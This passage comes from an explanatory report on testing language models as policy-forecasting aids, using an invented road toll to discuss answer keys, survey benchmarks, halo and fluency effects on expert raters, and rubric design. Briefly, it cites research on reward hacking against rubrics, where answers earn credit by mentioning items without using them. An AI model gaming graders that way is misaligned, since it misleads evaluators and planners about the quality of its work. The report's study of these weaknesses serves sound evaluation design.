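The invented toll has the same problem. If graders used version (c), with uncrowded trains, as the answer key, they would mark down a model for predicting that rail passengers would lose 5 minutes, even though that prediction would be correct in a city like version (d). The model would lose marks for including something the simulator leaves out. Graders can reduce this risk by running several simulators with different assumptions and counting a reply as wrong only if it conflicts with all of them. Where the simulators give different results, a good answer should identify what the result depends on.

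### Predictions checked against people's behaviour

Data on real people avoid the simulator's assumptions. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) uses six US household surveys to set 32 prediction tasks. A language model reads about a household's past behaviour, its members and the state of the economy, then predicts, for instance, the household's spending next year. Fourteen tasks involve a policy or a shock, such as the 2001 tax rebates, the 2008 stimulus payments or a job loss.

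For numerical answers, Huang and colleagues divide the language model's total error by the error of a very simple forecast, which assumes that nothing changes and nobody responds:

relative error = sum of |prediction − actual| / sum of |no-change forecast − actual|

A value below 1 means a smaller error than the simple forecast's. The best of 13 language models, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0.878, so its error was about 12 per cent smaller. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that the researchers trained separately on each task, scored 0.811. Some language models did worse than the simple forecast, including the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 1.304. Without this comparison, a reader could not tell whether a language model had predicted anything beyond the tendency of households to carry on as before.

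On the tasks with a policy or shock, Fable 5.1 reduced the error by 13.6 per cent. But language models tended to overestimate how strongly people respond. One survey question asked what share of a permanent 10 per cent rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median household said 5 per cent, while three of the leading models predicted 30 to 40 per cent. An analyst who relied on those predictions would greatly overestimate how much a permanent tax cut would raise spending, if households do what they say. That question was hypothetical, and even the tasks about real events rely on people's survey answers.

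Good predictions of ordinary behaviour did not guarantee good predictions of policy responses. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the tasks without a policy and averaged 16 of its predictions for each household. Its relative error on those tasks fell to 0.87, slightly better than Fable 5.1. Its error also fell on the policy tasks, which were kept out of training, but only to 1.13, which is worse than assuming no response.

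There is also a more basic difficulty, because the effect of a policy is a difference between two situations. Suppose that 60 per cent of commuters drive without a toll and 50 per cent with it. One simulation predicts 70 and 60 per cent. It is wrong by 10 points both times but gets the effect, a fall of 10 points, exactly right. Another predicts 58 and 55 per cent. Both figures look realistic, but the predicted effect is only 3 points. In general,

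error in the effect = error with the policy − error without it

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three language models simulate each participant in an experiment on climate messages. The 59,508 participants, from 62 countries, saw one of 11 messages about climate change or none, then reported their beliefs and their support for climate policies and had a chance to take environmental action. The models' answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23 to 24 points for two standard regressions fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error.

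Making the simulated people more realistic often made the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose between prompts using only participants who had seen no message, as a researcher would have to do before a real policy took effect. The most realistic prompt, which gave the language model examples of similar people's answers, increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, in one case from 8 points to 44. A prompt that asked the models to reason from a psychological theory reduced the error in eight of the nine, but its effect on realism was mixed, so Li and Ji would not have chosen it for its realism.

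Actions were harder to simulate than opinions. Climate beliefs and actions correlated at only 0.11 among real participants, but at 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations with the basic prompt and as high as 0.75 with another prompt. For a toll, the equivalent mistake would be to assume that everyone who supports cleaner air will leave the car at home.

The three models were small and already old in 2026, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about current models. But the equation applies to any model. A test of policy effects needs an answer key that contains effects, preferably from a randomised experiment or a well-designed comparison of places with and without the policy. Before-and-after counts like Seattle's would not be enough.

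### Setting up the test

The number of questions determines how precise a score can be. If a model answers n independent questions once each and gets a share p right, the standard error is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 32 per cent on 51 tax returns has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the score on other returns of the same kind could plausibly be from 19 to 45 per cent. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 240 returns. A comparison between two models can be more precise if both answer the same questions, because a difficult question lowers both scores.

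Several questions about one policy are worth less than the same number about different policies, since a model that forgets crowded trains once will probably forget them again. If each policy has m questions and the results within a policy have a correlation of r,

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If scores on questions about the same toll have a correlation of 0.5, fifty questions, five on each of ten tolls, give about as much information as 17 independent ones. For a fixed budget, adding new policies is usually better than adding more questions about the same toll.

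Repeated runs measure something else, how consistent a model is on the same question. Bock and colleagues ran each tax return four times and used two measures. If a model has a probability p of answering a particular question correctly,

probability that at least one of k runs is correct = 1 − (1 − p)^k

probability that all k runs are correct = p^k

If a model has a 70 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each of four independent runs, the chance that at least one answer is correct is 99 per cent, and the chance that all four are correct is 24 per cent. The first figure is relevant if an expert will look at all four answers and can recognise the right one. A planner who asks once and acts on the reply should care about consistency, which the second figure reflects. But consistency alone is not evidence of quality. In TransportBench, Llama 3 changed its answers least across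 five runs, mainly because it answered "true" almost 90 per cent of the time, and it was also the least accurate.

The wording of the prompt can change which model does best. DeepSeek V3.2 proposed the best-fitting plausible formula when Sfeir and colleagues provided the full data and a short request, but Claude 4 Sonnet did when they prescribed a series of steps. They ran each of these prompts only once per model, so chance may explain part of the change. When they later repeated another set-up five times, the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. A test of policy questions could ask about the same toll from the point of view of a planner, a commuter and a shop owner. The replies may reasonably emphasise different things, but the predicted traffic should not depend on who asks.

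Test designers also have to decide how much to hint. Telling a model to state all assumptions and consider different groups of travellers will probably improve its answers, but it also supplies part of what the question is testing. In the travel-choice study, when GPT-4o got the short request with full data, it left the constants for each mode out of every formula it proposed. When the prompt first told it to examine how many people chose each mode, it included them in every formula. So it could use the constants but did not always do so without a hint. Hints do not always work, though. Every prompt in that study suggested considering interactions with personal characteristics, but most formulas had none. Asking each question both with and without the hint would separate models that cannot account for differences between travellers from those that only need a reminder.

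Access to tools can matter as much as the choice of model, as o3's success at running its own code shows. Mathematica's *Trusting your LLM* describes a test of 35 analyses of US census data in which each model works once by reasoning alone and once with the data and the ability to run code. This separates what a model can answer unaided from what it can find out by calculation. A planner would usually want the version with tools, so a score without them may underestimate the system's usefulness. The record of tool use can also be worth grading. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, models research corporate tax questions over many steps, but only the final answer and its citations count towards the score. For a traffic forecast, that rule would give full marks to a correct figure even if the simulation used the wrong road network.

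The questions or outcomes may have been in a model's training data. Huang and colleagues tested for this by setting aside survey data released after 16 February 2026, when the training data for most of their models had already ended. The models did about as well on the new numerical tasks as on the old ones, which suggests that they were not reproducing memorised answers. Famous policies are riskier because their results are on public websites. If a model predicts that traffic on Seattle's SR 520 bridge would fall by 34 per cent, the figure may come from a copy of the government's report in its training data. Test designers can use policies whose results nobody has published yet, or change the numbers in an invented case. If the train in the invented city takes 45 minutes instead of 40, a memorised answer will be wrong, and a grader can work out the new one by hand.

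## Overall expert ratings and the effect of fluent writing

When a question has no answer key, the simplest way to grade a reply is to show it to someone who knows the field and ask for a score. An overall rating is a single score, or a few broad ones, for the general quality of an answer. Researchers who use several raters, questions and criteria usually take an average:

overall rating = sum of all scores / (raters × questions × criteria)

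The method takes little preparation and works on any reply, but each rater must decide what quality means. An expert who reads the toll memo based on version (c) may miss its assumption that the trains never fill up, and a score of 3 out of 4 does not show whether the expert noticed it.

### The Singapore toll study

*Beyond Words* (Ying, Li and Yu, 2024) used expert ratings on a question much like the city planner's. In it, a planner in Singapore wants to know how changing the toll on the Kallang–Paya Lebar Expressway would affect traffic volumes and speeds there. The study compared GPT-4 with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model designed to run on phones. Both models are long out of date.

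The toll problem had nine questions. Four took an elasticity approach and asked the model to advise on how to assess a price change at one toll gantry, list the data needed, describe how to estimate the elasticity, and find published elasticities for comparison. The other five used simulated car trips for one day and asked for scripts to check the data for errors, find the peak hours, select trips through the gantry and similar trips that avoided it, calculate generalised cost, and test how traffic would shift as the toll rose.

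Two transport experts scored the replies from 0 to 4 on understanding of the user's intent, interpretation of data and quality of recommendations. They also scored report generation on the five scripting questions. The study lists the better reply to each question, with a reason. GPT-4 gave the better reply to eight of the nine questions.

Many of the reasons for the ratings concern presentation. GPT-4 won the first question for its "clear, comprehensive, and actionable structure". On the question about trips through the gantry, both models wrote accurate scripts, but GPT-4 was rated higher for depth, clarity and more detailed explanations. On four of the five scripting questions, Phi-3-mini lost credit for being less innovative, even when the task was to find duplicates and missing values.

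Other reasons concern substance. When asked for published elasticities, Phi-3-mini included *Romeo and Juliet* in its references. But it narrowly won the question on how to estimate the elasticity, because it gave more steps, a formula and more advanced statistical techniques. A forecast can depend heavily on this estimate, as the UK's 50 per cent tax rate showed. The stated reason includes the formula but not whether the method would separate the effect of the toll from the effects of other changes at the same time.

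None of the four criteria mentions assumptions, heterogeneity or feedback. The criterion for recommendations, for example, is that they are relevant, actionable and innovative. An expert could mark down an omission under "interpretation of data", which requires work close to a human expert's, but nothing prompts them to look for one. A script for generalised cost could give every driver the same value of time, as in version (b), and still satisfy all four criteria. The last question asked the models to discuss the limitations of their approach, but the reason given for GPT-4's win there is that its analysis was more comprehensive and detailed, and no limitations are named.

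The questions also told the models which approach to use and took them through it step by step, so neither model had to decide what a sound forecast needs. That suits the study's purpose, which was to find out whether a model can help a planner who already knows the steps. But a high score is weak evidence of how well a model would do with only the planner's original question.

The preprint doesn't mention blinding or report how closely the two experts agreed. Readers can't tell whether the experts knew which reply came from the more famous model, or whether they scored separately and reached similar results.

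Ying, Li and Yu, in *Beyond words*, the version that a journal published in April 2025, give GPT-4 91 per cent for "real-world transport decision support". The abstract lists this beside 86 per cent on a geography-software exam and 81 per cent on questions about a traffic simulator, and does not explain how they calculated it. The 86 and 81 per cent are shares of questions with a known right answer. The toll questions in the preprint had no such key. Nor does 91 per cent match the share of questions that GPT-4 won there, which is 89 per cent. It could be a share of the available points. With the preprint's questions and criteria, the maximum for one set of scores is

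(4 questions × 3 criteria × 4 points) + (5 questions × 4 criteria × 4 points) = 128

and 91 per cent would be 116 or 117 points. In that case the figure measures how much the experts liked the replies, and a planner should not read it as a 91 per cent chance that the advice is right.

### Halo effects

Raters who form a good general impression tend to let it raise their scores for particular qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. A reply with neat headings then gets a higher mark for its data analysis too. In a simple model,

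score on a criterion = quality on that criterion + effect of general impression + random error

Suppose an expert reads two memos about the invented city. The first uses version (c), omits the crowded trains and is beautifully written. The second uses version (d), gets everything right and is hard to read. On the Singapore criteria, the first deserves 4 for intent, 2 for data, 2 for recommendations and 4 for the report, a total of 12. The second deserves 4, 4, 4 and 1, a total of 13. If the good writing leads the expert to unintentionally raise the first memo's scores for data and recommendations by one point each, that memo wins by 14 to 13, because presentation has affected three scores instead of one.

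Recruiting more raters doesn't solve this if they share the same weakness. For an average of independent raters,

mean squared error = shared bias² + (variance of one rater's random error / number of raters)

If raters share a bias of 0.5 points and each rater's random error has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the root-mean-square error of their average rating is about 0.75 points with two raters and 0.53 with 20. Adding more raters cannot bring it below 0.5. Raters who share a bias also tend to agree with each other, so agreement alone does not rule out a halo effect.

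The Singapore results are consistent with a halo effect but do not demonstrate one, because GPT-4 was also the stronger model on the exams, and a better model may deserve higher scores on every criterion.

### Equations, confidence and explanations

Experiments provide better evidence, because researchers can change the presentation while keeping the substance fixed. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research reports. They judged the quality of the research in two published abstracts, one from evolutionary anthropology and one from sociology. Eriksson had added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, and the sentence contained an equation that made no sense in context. Participants tended to rate the research higher when its abstract included the equation.

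The effect did not appear among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. Transport modellers are probably closer to that group, so the result does not imply that the Singapore experts were swayed by a formula. The effect is more worrying for panels of planners, officials or general policy specialists, who may know a city very well but be unable to tell whether an elasticity formula fits the problem.

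Confident wording may have a similar effect. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of language models in social simulation, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research to warn that fluency, assertiveness and apparent authority can make evaluators overestimate factual or analytical quality. For a toll forecast, this would favour "revenue will be 20,000 dollars" over "revenue will probably be between 15,000 and 22,000 dollars", although the second may be more honest.

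In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that students were no more accurate at judging a language model's answers when they also saw its justifications. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a test in maths and English judged whether the model's answers to competition-style maths problems were right. Half of the 40 answers in the pool were wrong. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with the model's justification. They judged 83.6 per cent correctly without the justifications and 80.9 per cent with them.

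With 152 judgments of each kind, the difference is about four judgments, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore does not establish that justifications make readers worse at spotting errors, but it found no sign that they made these readers better. Zhu and colleagues also cite other researchers' experiments in which explanations raised people's confidence in wrong answers even when the extra text added no information.

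To study the problem on a larger scale, they define a measure called balanced verifiability. They first sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without seeing the justification. Then

balanced verifiability = average over the four groups of the share judged correctly with the justification

The equal weights stop a rater from getting a good score by accepting every answer. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, such a rater is also correct 90 per cent of the time, but scores only 0.5 on this measure, the same as guessing.

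Most of these larger tests used language models as raters, after a check showed that they agreed moderately with the students. In one model family, Zhu and colleagues compared versions before and after preference tuning, a stage of training that teaches a model to produce the replies people prefer. The comparison used wrong answers to school maths problems that the raters had accepted as right when shown no justification. When shown the justification, the raters caught 72 per cent of these wrong answers from the earlier version and 60 per cent from the later one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that tuning made the justifications for wrong answers more fluent, which removed clues to the errors. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

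Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to give justifications that were harder to verify, and this difference appeared mostly in wrong answers. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but readers may find those mistakes harder to detect. All these questions had definite answers in maths or general knowledge, while a toll forecast gives readers even less to check against.

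Rewriting the justifications in a different style did not help, but two methods that brought in information from outside the original reply did. For maths, the system compared the reply with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, it used an external fact-check. A rater of toll memos could similarly compare several forecasts and ask why one has rail passengers losing five minutes while another has them losing nothing.

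### Believable simulations

Researchers who build simulations with language models are also tempted to accept what reads well. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers in which language models play interacting people. In 22 of them, the main evidence that the simulation was valid was entirely subjective, and 15 had no other kind of evidence. Subjective evidence includes human or automated ratings of how believable the simulated people seem, and loose comparisons with well-known social patterns. The expert judges were often the papers' own authors.

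A judgment of believability can miss errors in the size of an effect, and policy questions are mostly about size. One simulation of Reddit in the review reproduced the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike leads other users to follow. Its creators compared the results with human data and found that the effect was too strong in the simulation. Someone reading the simulated posts could have recognised a familiar pattern and found it convincing, but they would have needed the human data to see that its size was wrong.

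Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) argue in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that papers often treat evidence about individual agents as evidence about the whole simulation. A simulated commuter may explain very well why she takes the train, even though the model sets no limit on how many people can board. They also argue that a model that reproduces a known pattern is still unsuitable for testing a new policy unless its mechanism is plausible. For example, versions (c) and (d) of the invented city fit the same counts from before the toll but predict that different people will lose.

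### A proposed test of raters

Taillandier and colleagues use the term "fluency fallacy" for evaluators' failure to distinguish valid from invalid decisions by simulated people when a fluent explanation accompanies both. They propose a way to measure it, but have not yet applied it to any raters. The test needs a set of decisions already known to be valid or invalid, for instance because an invalid one breaks the simulation's budget rules. Raters score each decision for plausibility, and researchers then calculate the area under the curve, or AUC:

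AUC = probability that a randomly chosen valid case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, counting ties as half

fluency fallacy index = 1 − AUC

An AUC of 1 means the ratings separate the two groups perfectly. At 0.5 the raters do no better than chance, and below 0.5 the invalid cases tend to get the higher ratings.

The same calculation works for policy memos. Suppose an expert rates three sound memos on tolls 5, 3 and 2 out of 5, and three with serious omissions 4, 4 and 1. There are nine ways to pair a sound memo with an unsound one. The sound memo has the higher rating in five of them, so the AUC is 5/9, or 0.56. The sound memos also have the higher average rating, 3.3 against 3.0, but an expert with this record would be little help in choosing between two memos. A real test would need far more than six memos to give a reliable estimate, and the organisers would have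 to plant and verify the omissions.

A low AUC does not prove that fluency is to blame, since the raters might be careless or know too little about tolls. To isolate the effect of writing, researchers would have to prepare a polished and a plain version of each memo, with the same assumptions and numbers in both. Suppose that average ratings out of 4 came out like this:

| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
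| Sound method | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Serious omission | 3.2 | 2.4 |

In these invented results, polish adds 0.8 points and a sound method adds 0.4, so the polished memo with a serious omission scores higher than the plain memo without one.

Taillandier and colleagues expect the fallacy to be worst where the material is complex and feedback is slow, such as in policy deliberation. They also suspect that subject experts with no background in simulation may be especially vulnerable, because they concentrate on whether the simulated people seem realistic. Both are hypotheses, but the second is worth testing before anyone recruits a panel, because it implies that a transport planner and a transport modeller might rate the same memo quite differently.

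### When clear writing deserves credit

A policymaker has good reasons to prefer the clearer of two answers. A minister who misunderstands a correct forecast may make the same mistake as one who receives a wrong forecast. Clear writing also exposes an analysis to criticism. If a memo states that every driver values time at 20 dollars an hour, a reader can object, while the same assumption may go unnoticed for years in an unlabelled spreadsheet cell. The Office for Statistics Regulation's complaint about HMRC's tax estimates was largely about this kind of clarity.

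Clarity can also be a sign of competence. In the Singapore study, the model that the experts preferred also did better on all three multiple-choice exams, where presentation could not affect the score. When one model is much weaker than the other, a general impression may be enough to choose between them.

That argument has become weaker as models have improved, because fluency helps graders only when good and bad answers differ in it. In 2024, a small model's answer could be recognisably bad because its reference list included a Shakespeare play. Nearly all replies from the leading models of late 2026 are well organised and grammatical, including those that leave out the free bridge, so graders can no longer infer much about the method from good prose.

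One compromise is to give clarity its own score. A city could then decide that method counts for 80 per cent and presentation for 20, and anyone who disagreed could change the weights. But presentation may still influence raters' other judgments. In the Singapore study, report generation had its own score on the scripting questions, yet the explanations still cite better structure and more detailed explanation as reasons for choosing GPT-4 overall. In the earlier example of the two memos, the halo effect changed the winner even though presentation had its own score.

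### Telling raters to ignore style

An alternative is to ask raters to disregard the writing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentEconomist*, a study of their own system of the same name, which helps economists turn an idea into a simulation experiment. The 15 participants were doctoral students working on economic modelling or simulation. Each worked on an economic idea with a general-purpose model, usually GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, and then with AgentEconomist. They scored the resulting hypotheses from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, with written instructions not to score writing style, verbosity or rhetorical confidence.

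AgentEconomist did better, most clearly on the use of literature (an average of 4.50 against 3.11) and novelty (4.05 against 3.12). The criteria suited policy-modelling questions better than those in Singapore. One was whether the hypothesis explained every step from the policy to the outcome, including how individual behaviour produces the overall result.

Every participant received the instruction, so the study cannot show whether it worked. There were also two obstacles to following it. The form named both systems, which the participants had just used, so they knew which hypothesis came from the researchers' own product. The first of the eight criteria, clarity and structure, listed "professional language" as grounds for a high score, and that is hard to judge while ignoring style.

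Chen and colleagues also had a language model score the hypotheses without telling it which system wrote them. It scored the general-purpose models slightly higher on clarity, while the participating economists rated AgentEconomist as equal or better. Chen and colleagues think the model favoured shorter, smoother text and the economists valued the extra detail. Automated graders do have stylistic biases, but the economists also knew which system they were scoring, which could have affected their ratings. The study has no way to separate the two explanations.

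A proper test would assign raters at random to a form with the instruction or one without it, and give both groups the polished and plain memos described above. Then

effect of the instruction = (polished − plain, without the instruction) − (polished − plain, with it)

where each term is an average rating. If polish is worth 0.8 points to ordinary raters and 0.3 to those told to ignore it, the instruction has removed 0.5 points of bias. The researchers would also need to check that the instructed raters had become better at telling sound memos from unsound ones. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier attempts to stop people relying too much on AI made them more sceptical in general, without making them better at knowing when to trust it. Raters warned about fluent writing might likewise mark every well-written memo down, including the correct ones.

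A more drastic option is to remove the prose. Taillandier and colleagues recommend judging simulated people by records of what they did, such as payments, movements and votes, without their explanations. For a toll memo, an assistant could copy out the assumptions, equations and results, and the experts could score those before they saw the full text. They would quickly notice if a caveat in the memo was unused, because nothing in the calculation would reflect it. The assistant would have to avoid repairing the memo, because they might fill in a missing assumption without noticing that the original never stated it.

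## Rubrics that separate method from presentation

Copying the assumptions and equations out of every memo takes time. Graders can get much of the same benefit by asking narrower questions about the full text. A rubric is a written list of criteria. The grader judges each one separately, then combines the judgments into a score, usually with weights. If one criterion is whether a toll memo accounts for crowded trains, the grader has to check the memo for that, however much they like the writing.

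Two large tests from 2025 are useful precedents. For HealthBench, Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for 5,000 health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later Chinese medical test, gives HealthBench's total as 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 101 research questions on subjects from business planning to history, each with 20 to 43 criteria. Neither HealthBench nor *ResearchRubrics* covers policy modelling, but both use open-ended questions where two good answers can look quite different.

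### Building a rubric

Rubric writers should begin by solving the question themselves, because some omissions, such as ignoring crowded trains, matter for some questions but not others. ResearchRubrics relied on experts who had strong technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but who were not specialists in every question. For a toll forecast, at least one rubric writer should be able to build the model.

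Next, the rubric writers list what a sound answer must do, preferably before they have seen any model's answer. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made this a rule, because writers who have read the answers may fit the criteria to them. Two annotators worked independently on each rubric, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria they agreed on. A further check removed contradictions and overlaps.

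Each point then becomes a yes-or-no criterion about one thing. "Models drivers' response and reports results by value of time" should be two criteria, because a grader may tick the combined one after finding only half of it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which an automated grader gave credit that three stronger models all refused. In about a third of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer was missing at least one. Sharma and colleagues also tried giving half credit, but experts and automated graders agreed much better when the only options were yes and no.

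ResearchRubrics gives each criterion a weight from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted +4 or +5 cover things without which an answer is fundamentally flawed, while a criterion weighted +1 covers a welcome detail. Negative criteria describe errors, and an answer loses points for each one it contains. Zheng and colleagues give all their criteria equal weight, and they acknowledge that this ignores how serious different mistakes are.

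Finally, the authors score some sample answers and revise the rubric if the results make no sense. The four versions of the toll memo are a natural set to try. In a pilot, Zheng and colleagues found that short rubrics missed essential content and long ones spread the score over minor details. Most of their cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, so they used 30 for every case.

Rubrics like these take a lot of work. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question. A city that wanted rubrics of that quality for ten policies would need roughly seven weeks of one expert's time.

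### Scoring the toll answers

The usual score is

score = points earned, after deductions / total positive points available

with any negative result raised to zero. A rubric for the invented toll might have five positive criteria, worth 20 points in total, and one negative criterion.

Suppose a plainly written answer reaches the results of version (d), with two groups of travellers and crowded trains, but tests no other assumptions and never states a clear conclusion. A polished answer warns that drivers may respond to the toll, that people value time differently, that trains may fill up and that the results are sensitive to all of this. It then multiplies 10,000 cars by 4 dollars and confidently recommends the toll. The polished answer's score depends on whether the first four criteria can be met by mentioning these points or only by using them in the calculation.

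| Criterion | Points | Plain answer | Polished answer, if criteria say "mentions" | Polished answer, if criteria say "uses" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural response | +5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Results by value of time | +5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Crowding on the alternative | +4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sensitivity to assumptions | +3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Clear conclusion | +3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Computes revenue as if nobody responds | −5 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
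| Total | 20 available | 14 | 15 | −2 |
| Score | | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0 |

With "mentions" in the rubric, the polished answer outscores the plain one despite giving a revenue figure twice the correct value, but with "uses" it scores zero. The plain answer scores 0.70 under either wording, because an answer that uses crowding in its calculation also mentions it.

A good "uses" criterion describes something a grader can find in the working:

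| "Mentions" wording | "Uses" wording |
|---|---|
| Discusses how drivers may respond | Calculates revenue from the number of cars after drivers respond |
| Notes that people value time differently | Gives a gain or loss for at least two groups with different values of time |
| Acknowledges possible crowding on trains | Makes the rail journey longer as passenger numbers rise |
| Recognises uncertainty | Recalculates a result with at least one different assumption |

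There is evidence that "mentions" criteria are easy to exploit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited a small model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them with a conventional rubric. Adding a mention of a specific item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The equivalent in the toll example would be gaining marks for the phrase "rail capacity" and losing almost none for leaving out the revenue forecast.

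Many existing rubrics consist mostly of such criteria, which are much easier to write than criteria covering all the ways an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Less than 9 per cent depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. For HealthBench, the shares were 76 and 23 per cent.

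The treatment of deductions also matters. Raising negative scores to zero means that the polished answer, under the "uses" wording, does no worse than a blank page. Sharma and colleagues' formula has no such floor. Mahmoud and colleagues use a formula that gives points for avoiding errors:

score = (positive points earned + points for errors avoided) / all points, ignoring minus signs

On the toll rubric, the plain answer would score (14 + 5) / 25 = 0.76 and the polished one 3 / 25 = 0.12. A blank page would score 5 / 25 = 0.20, since it contains no errors. Scoring a blank page above the polished answer has some appeal, because a confident forecast of twice the real revenue can do more harm than no forecast. But people reading the results would need to know that an answer can score 0.20 without containing anything.

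### Requirements that other points cannot offset

A third memo uses version (c), where the trains never fill up. It includes drivers' response, results by value of time, a sensitivity test of another assumption and a clear conclusion. Even with the "uses" wording, it scores 16/20 = 0.80 and beats the plain answer's 0.70. It loses 4 points for missing the crowded trains but gains 6 for the sensitivity test and the conclusion. Yet a planner reading it would think that nobody loses, when two-thirds of travellers do.

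A higher weight for crowding would fix this example, but the same problem could return with another criterion. ResearchRubrics calls its ±4 and ±5 criteria mandatory, yet adds them up with all the others. It notes that a score of 60 per cent could mean dangerous gaps in the essentials or merely a lack of polish.

A minimum requirement avoids the problem. If the planner has asked who would lose, the rubric can fail any answer that ignores crowding, or cap its score at, say, 0.40. Another option, from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, is to group related criteria and award the points only when an answer meets all of them. If the toll rubric grouped its first three criteria, worth 14 points, the plain answer would still score 0.70, and the third memo would drop to 6/20 = 0.30. The same paper adds a "failure clause" to each group, which names an error that cancels the group's points whatever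 else the answer contains. For the toll rubric, an obvious choice is calculating revenue as if nobody responds to the toll.

The organisers should apply these rules in a formula instead of leaving them to the grader's judgment. Zhang and colleagues found that language models given a correct human-written rubric still let other qualities make up for missing essential requirements. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The automated grader wrote that answer B lacked one, then chose B for its better explanation.

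However, strict rules increase the effect of each grading mistake on the score. If a grader overlooks a single sentence about train times, the plain answer loses all 14 points of its block. It is therefore sensible to have only a few minimum requirements and to ask a second person to check any answer that fails one.

Zheng and colleagues set a different kind of minimum, based on the number of criteria an answer meets. To choose the number, they asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians grade the replies. The average was 10.2 criteria out of 30, so an answer now has to meet at least 10 to earn anything:

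credit for a case = max(0, criteria met − 9) / 21

An answer that meets 9 of 30 criteria gets no credit instead of 30 per cent, and one that meets 16 gets 33 per cent instead of 53. Across 11 language models, the average share of criteria met ranged from 39.6 to 52.1 per cent, but the average credit ranged from only 17.8 to 32.9 per cent. Another 2,608 answers fell just short of earning credit, with 8 or 9 criteria met, and four-fifths of what they lacked was specific to the patient's case.

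This threshold catches answers that contain too little, but any ten criteria satisfy it, so an answer can pass without meeting the most important one. On the toll rubric, the memo that omits crowded trains would pass a threshold of three positive criteria.

The physicians' results are another reason for caution. Their answers met 34 per cent of the criteria, fewer than any language model's answers met, although a stricter grader scored the models. The models may have given better advice, but the physicians may also have written only what they thought the patient needed, and a list of 30 criteria favours answers that cover more points.

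Another safeguard is to score presentation separately. In the toll rubric, the first four criteria and the deduction concern method, and the clear conclusion concerns presentation. The plain answer gets 14/17 = 0.82 for method and 0/3 for presentation, while the polished one gets 0 for method and 3/3 for presentation. A city could require at least 0.70 for method before it considers presentation. The distinction matters because general criteria are often easier to meet. In ClinConsensus, models met 60 per cent of recurring criteria, such as those about communication, disclaimers and safety rules, but only 39 per cent of those about the clinical content of the case.

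Some criteria involve both presentation and method. A criterion about a memo's conclusion, for example, might cover both whether the conclusion is clear, which is presentation, and whether the analysis supports it, which is method. Rubric writers should split such a criterion in two, or a memo will earn method points for stating its conclusion confidently.

### Methods the authors did not foresee

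Rubrics can also give good work low scores. Suppose an analyst has records from a similar bridge that began charging a toll, and uses them to estimate how drivers in different income bands respond to a toll. The forecast may be better than one built on assumed values of time, but it fails the criterion "reports results by value of time". Zhang and colleagues give an example of the same fault, in which a model-written rubric for a program that translates database queries required a particular software library that the user had not requested.

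Authors can avoid some of this by describing the purpose of a step instead of the technique. "Reports effects separately for groups that the toll would affect differently" accepts both income bands and values of time. Other criteria can depend on the method the answer chooses:

| If the answer uses | It must also |
|---|---|
| An elasticity | Justify applying it to a bridge that had no toll before |
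| Values of time | Recalculate travel times until nobody would gain by switching |
| An agent-based simulation | Report how much the results vary between runs |

The score then counts only the criteria that apply:

score = points earned / positive points available for the chosen method

The criteria for each method should be worth the same total points and check for the same important omissions. If the rubric omitted the crowding criterion for answers that use an elasticity, a memo that ignored crowding on the trains could score 16/16. This would reward models for choosing the method with the fewest criteria.

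The closest research is on criteria that depend on each other. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, point out that an ordinary sum gives credit for a later step even when the step it relies on is missing. In the toll rubric, a sensitivity test is worth little if the calculation has no behavioural response to vary. Their method reduces the credit instead of removing it. For a criterion that depends on one other,

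adjusted result = grader's result × (p + (1 − p) × r)

where p is the probability that the answer meets the earlier criterion and r is the share of credit to keep if it does not. Lv and colleagues set r at 0.6 for a weak dependence, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 where the later criterion would not apply at all. With a strong dependence, a sensitivity test in an answer without any behavioural response would earn 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 points.

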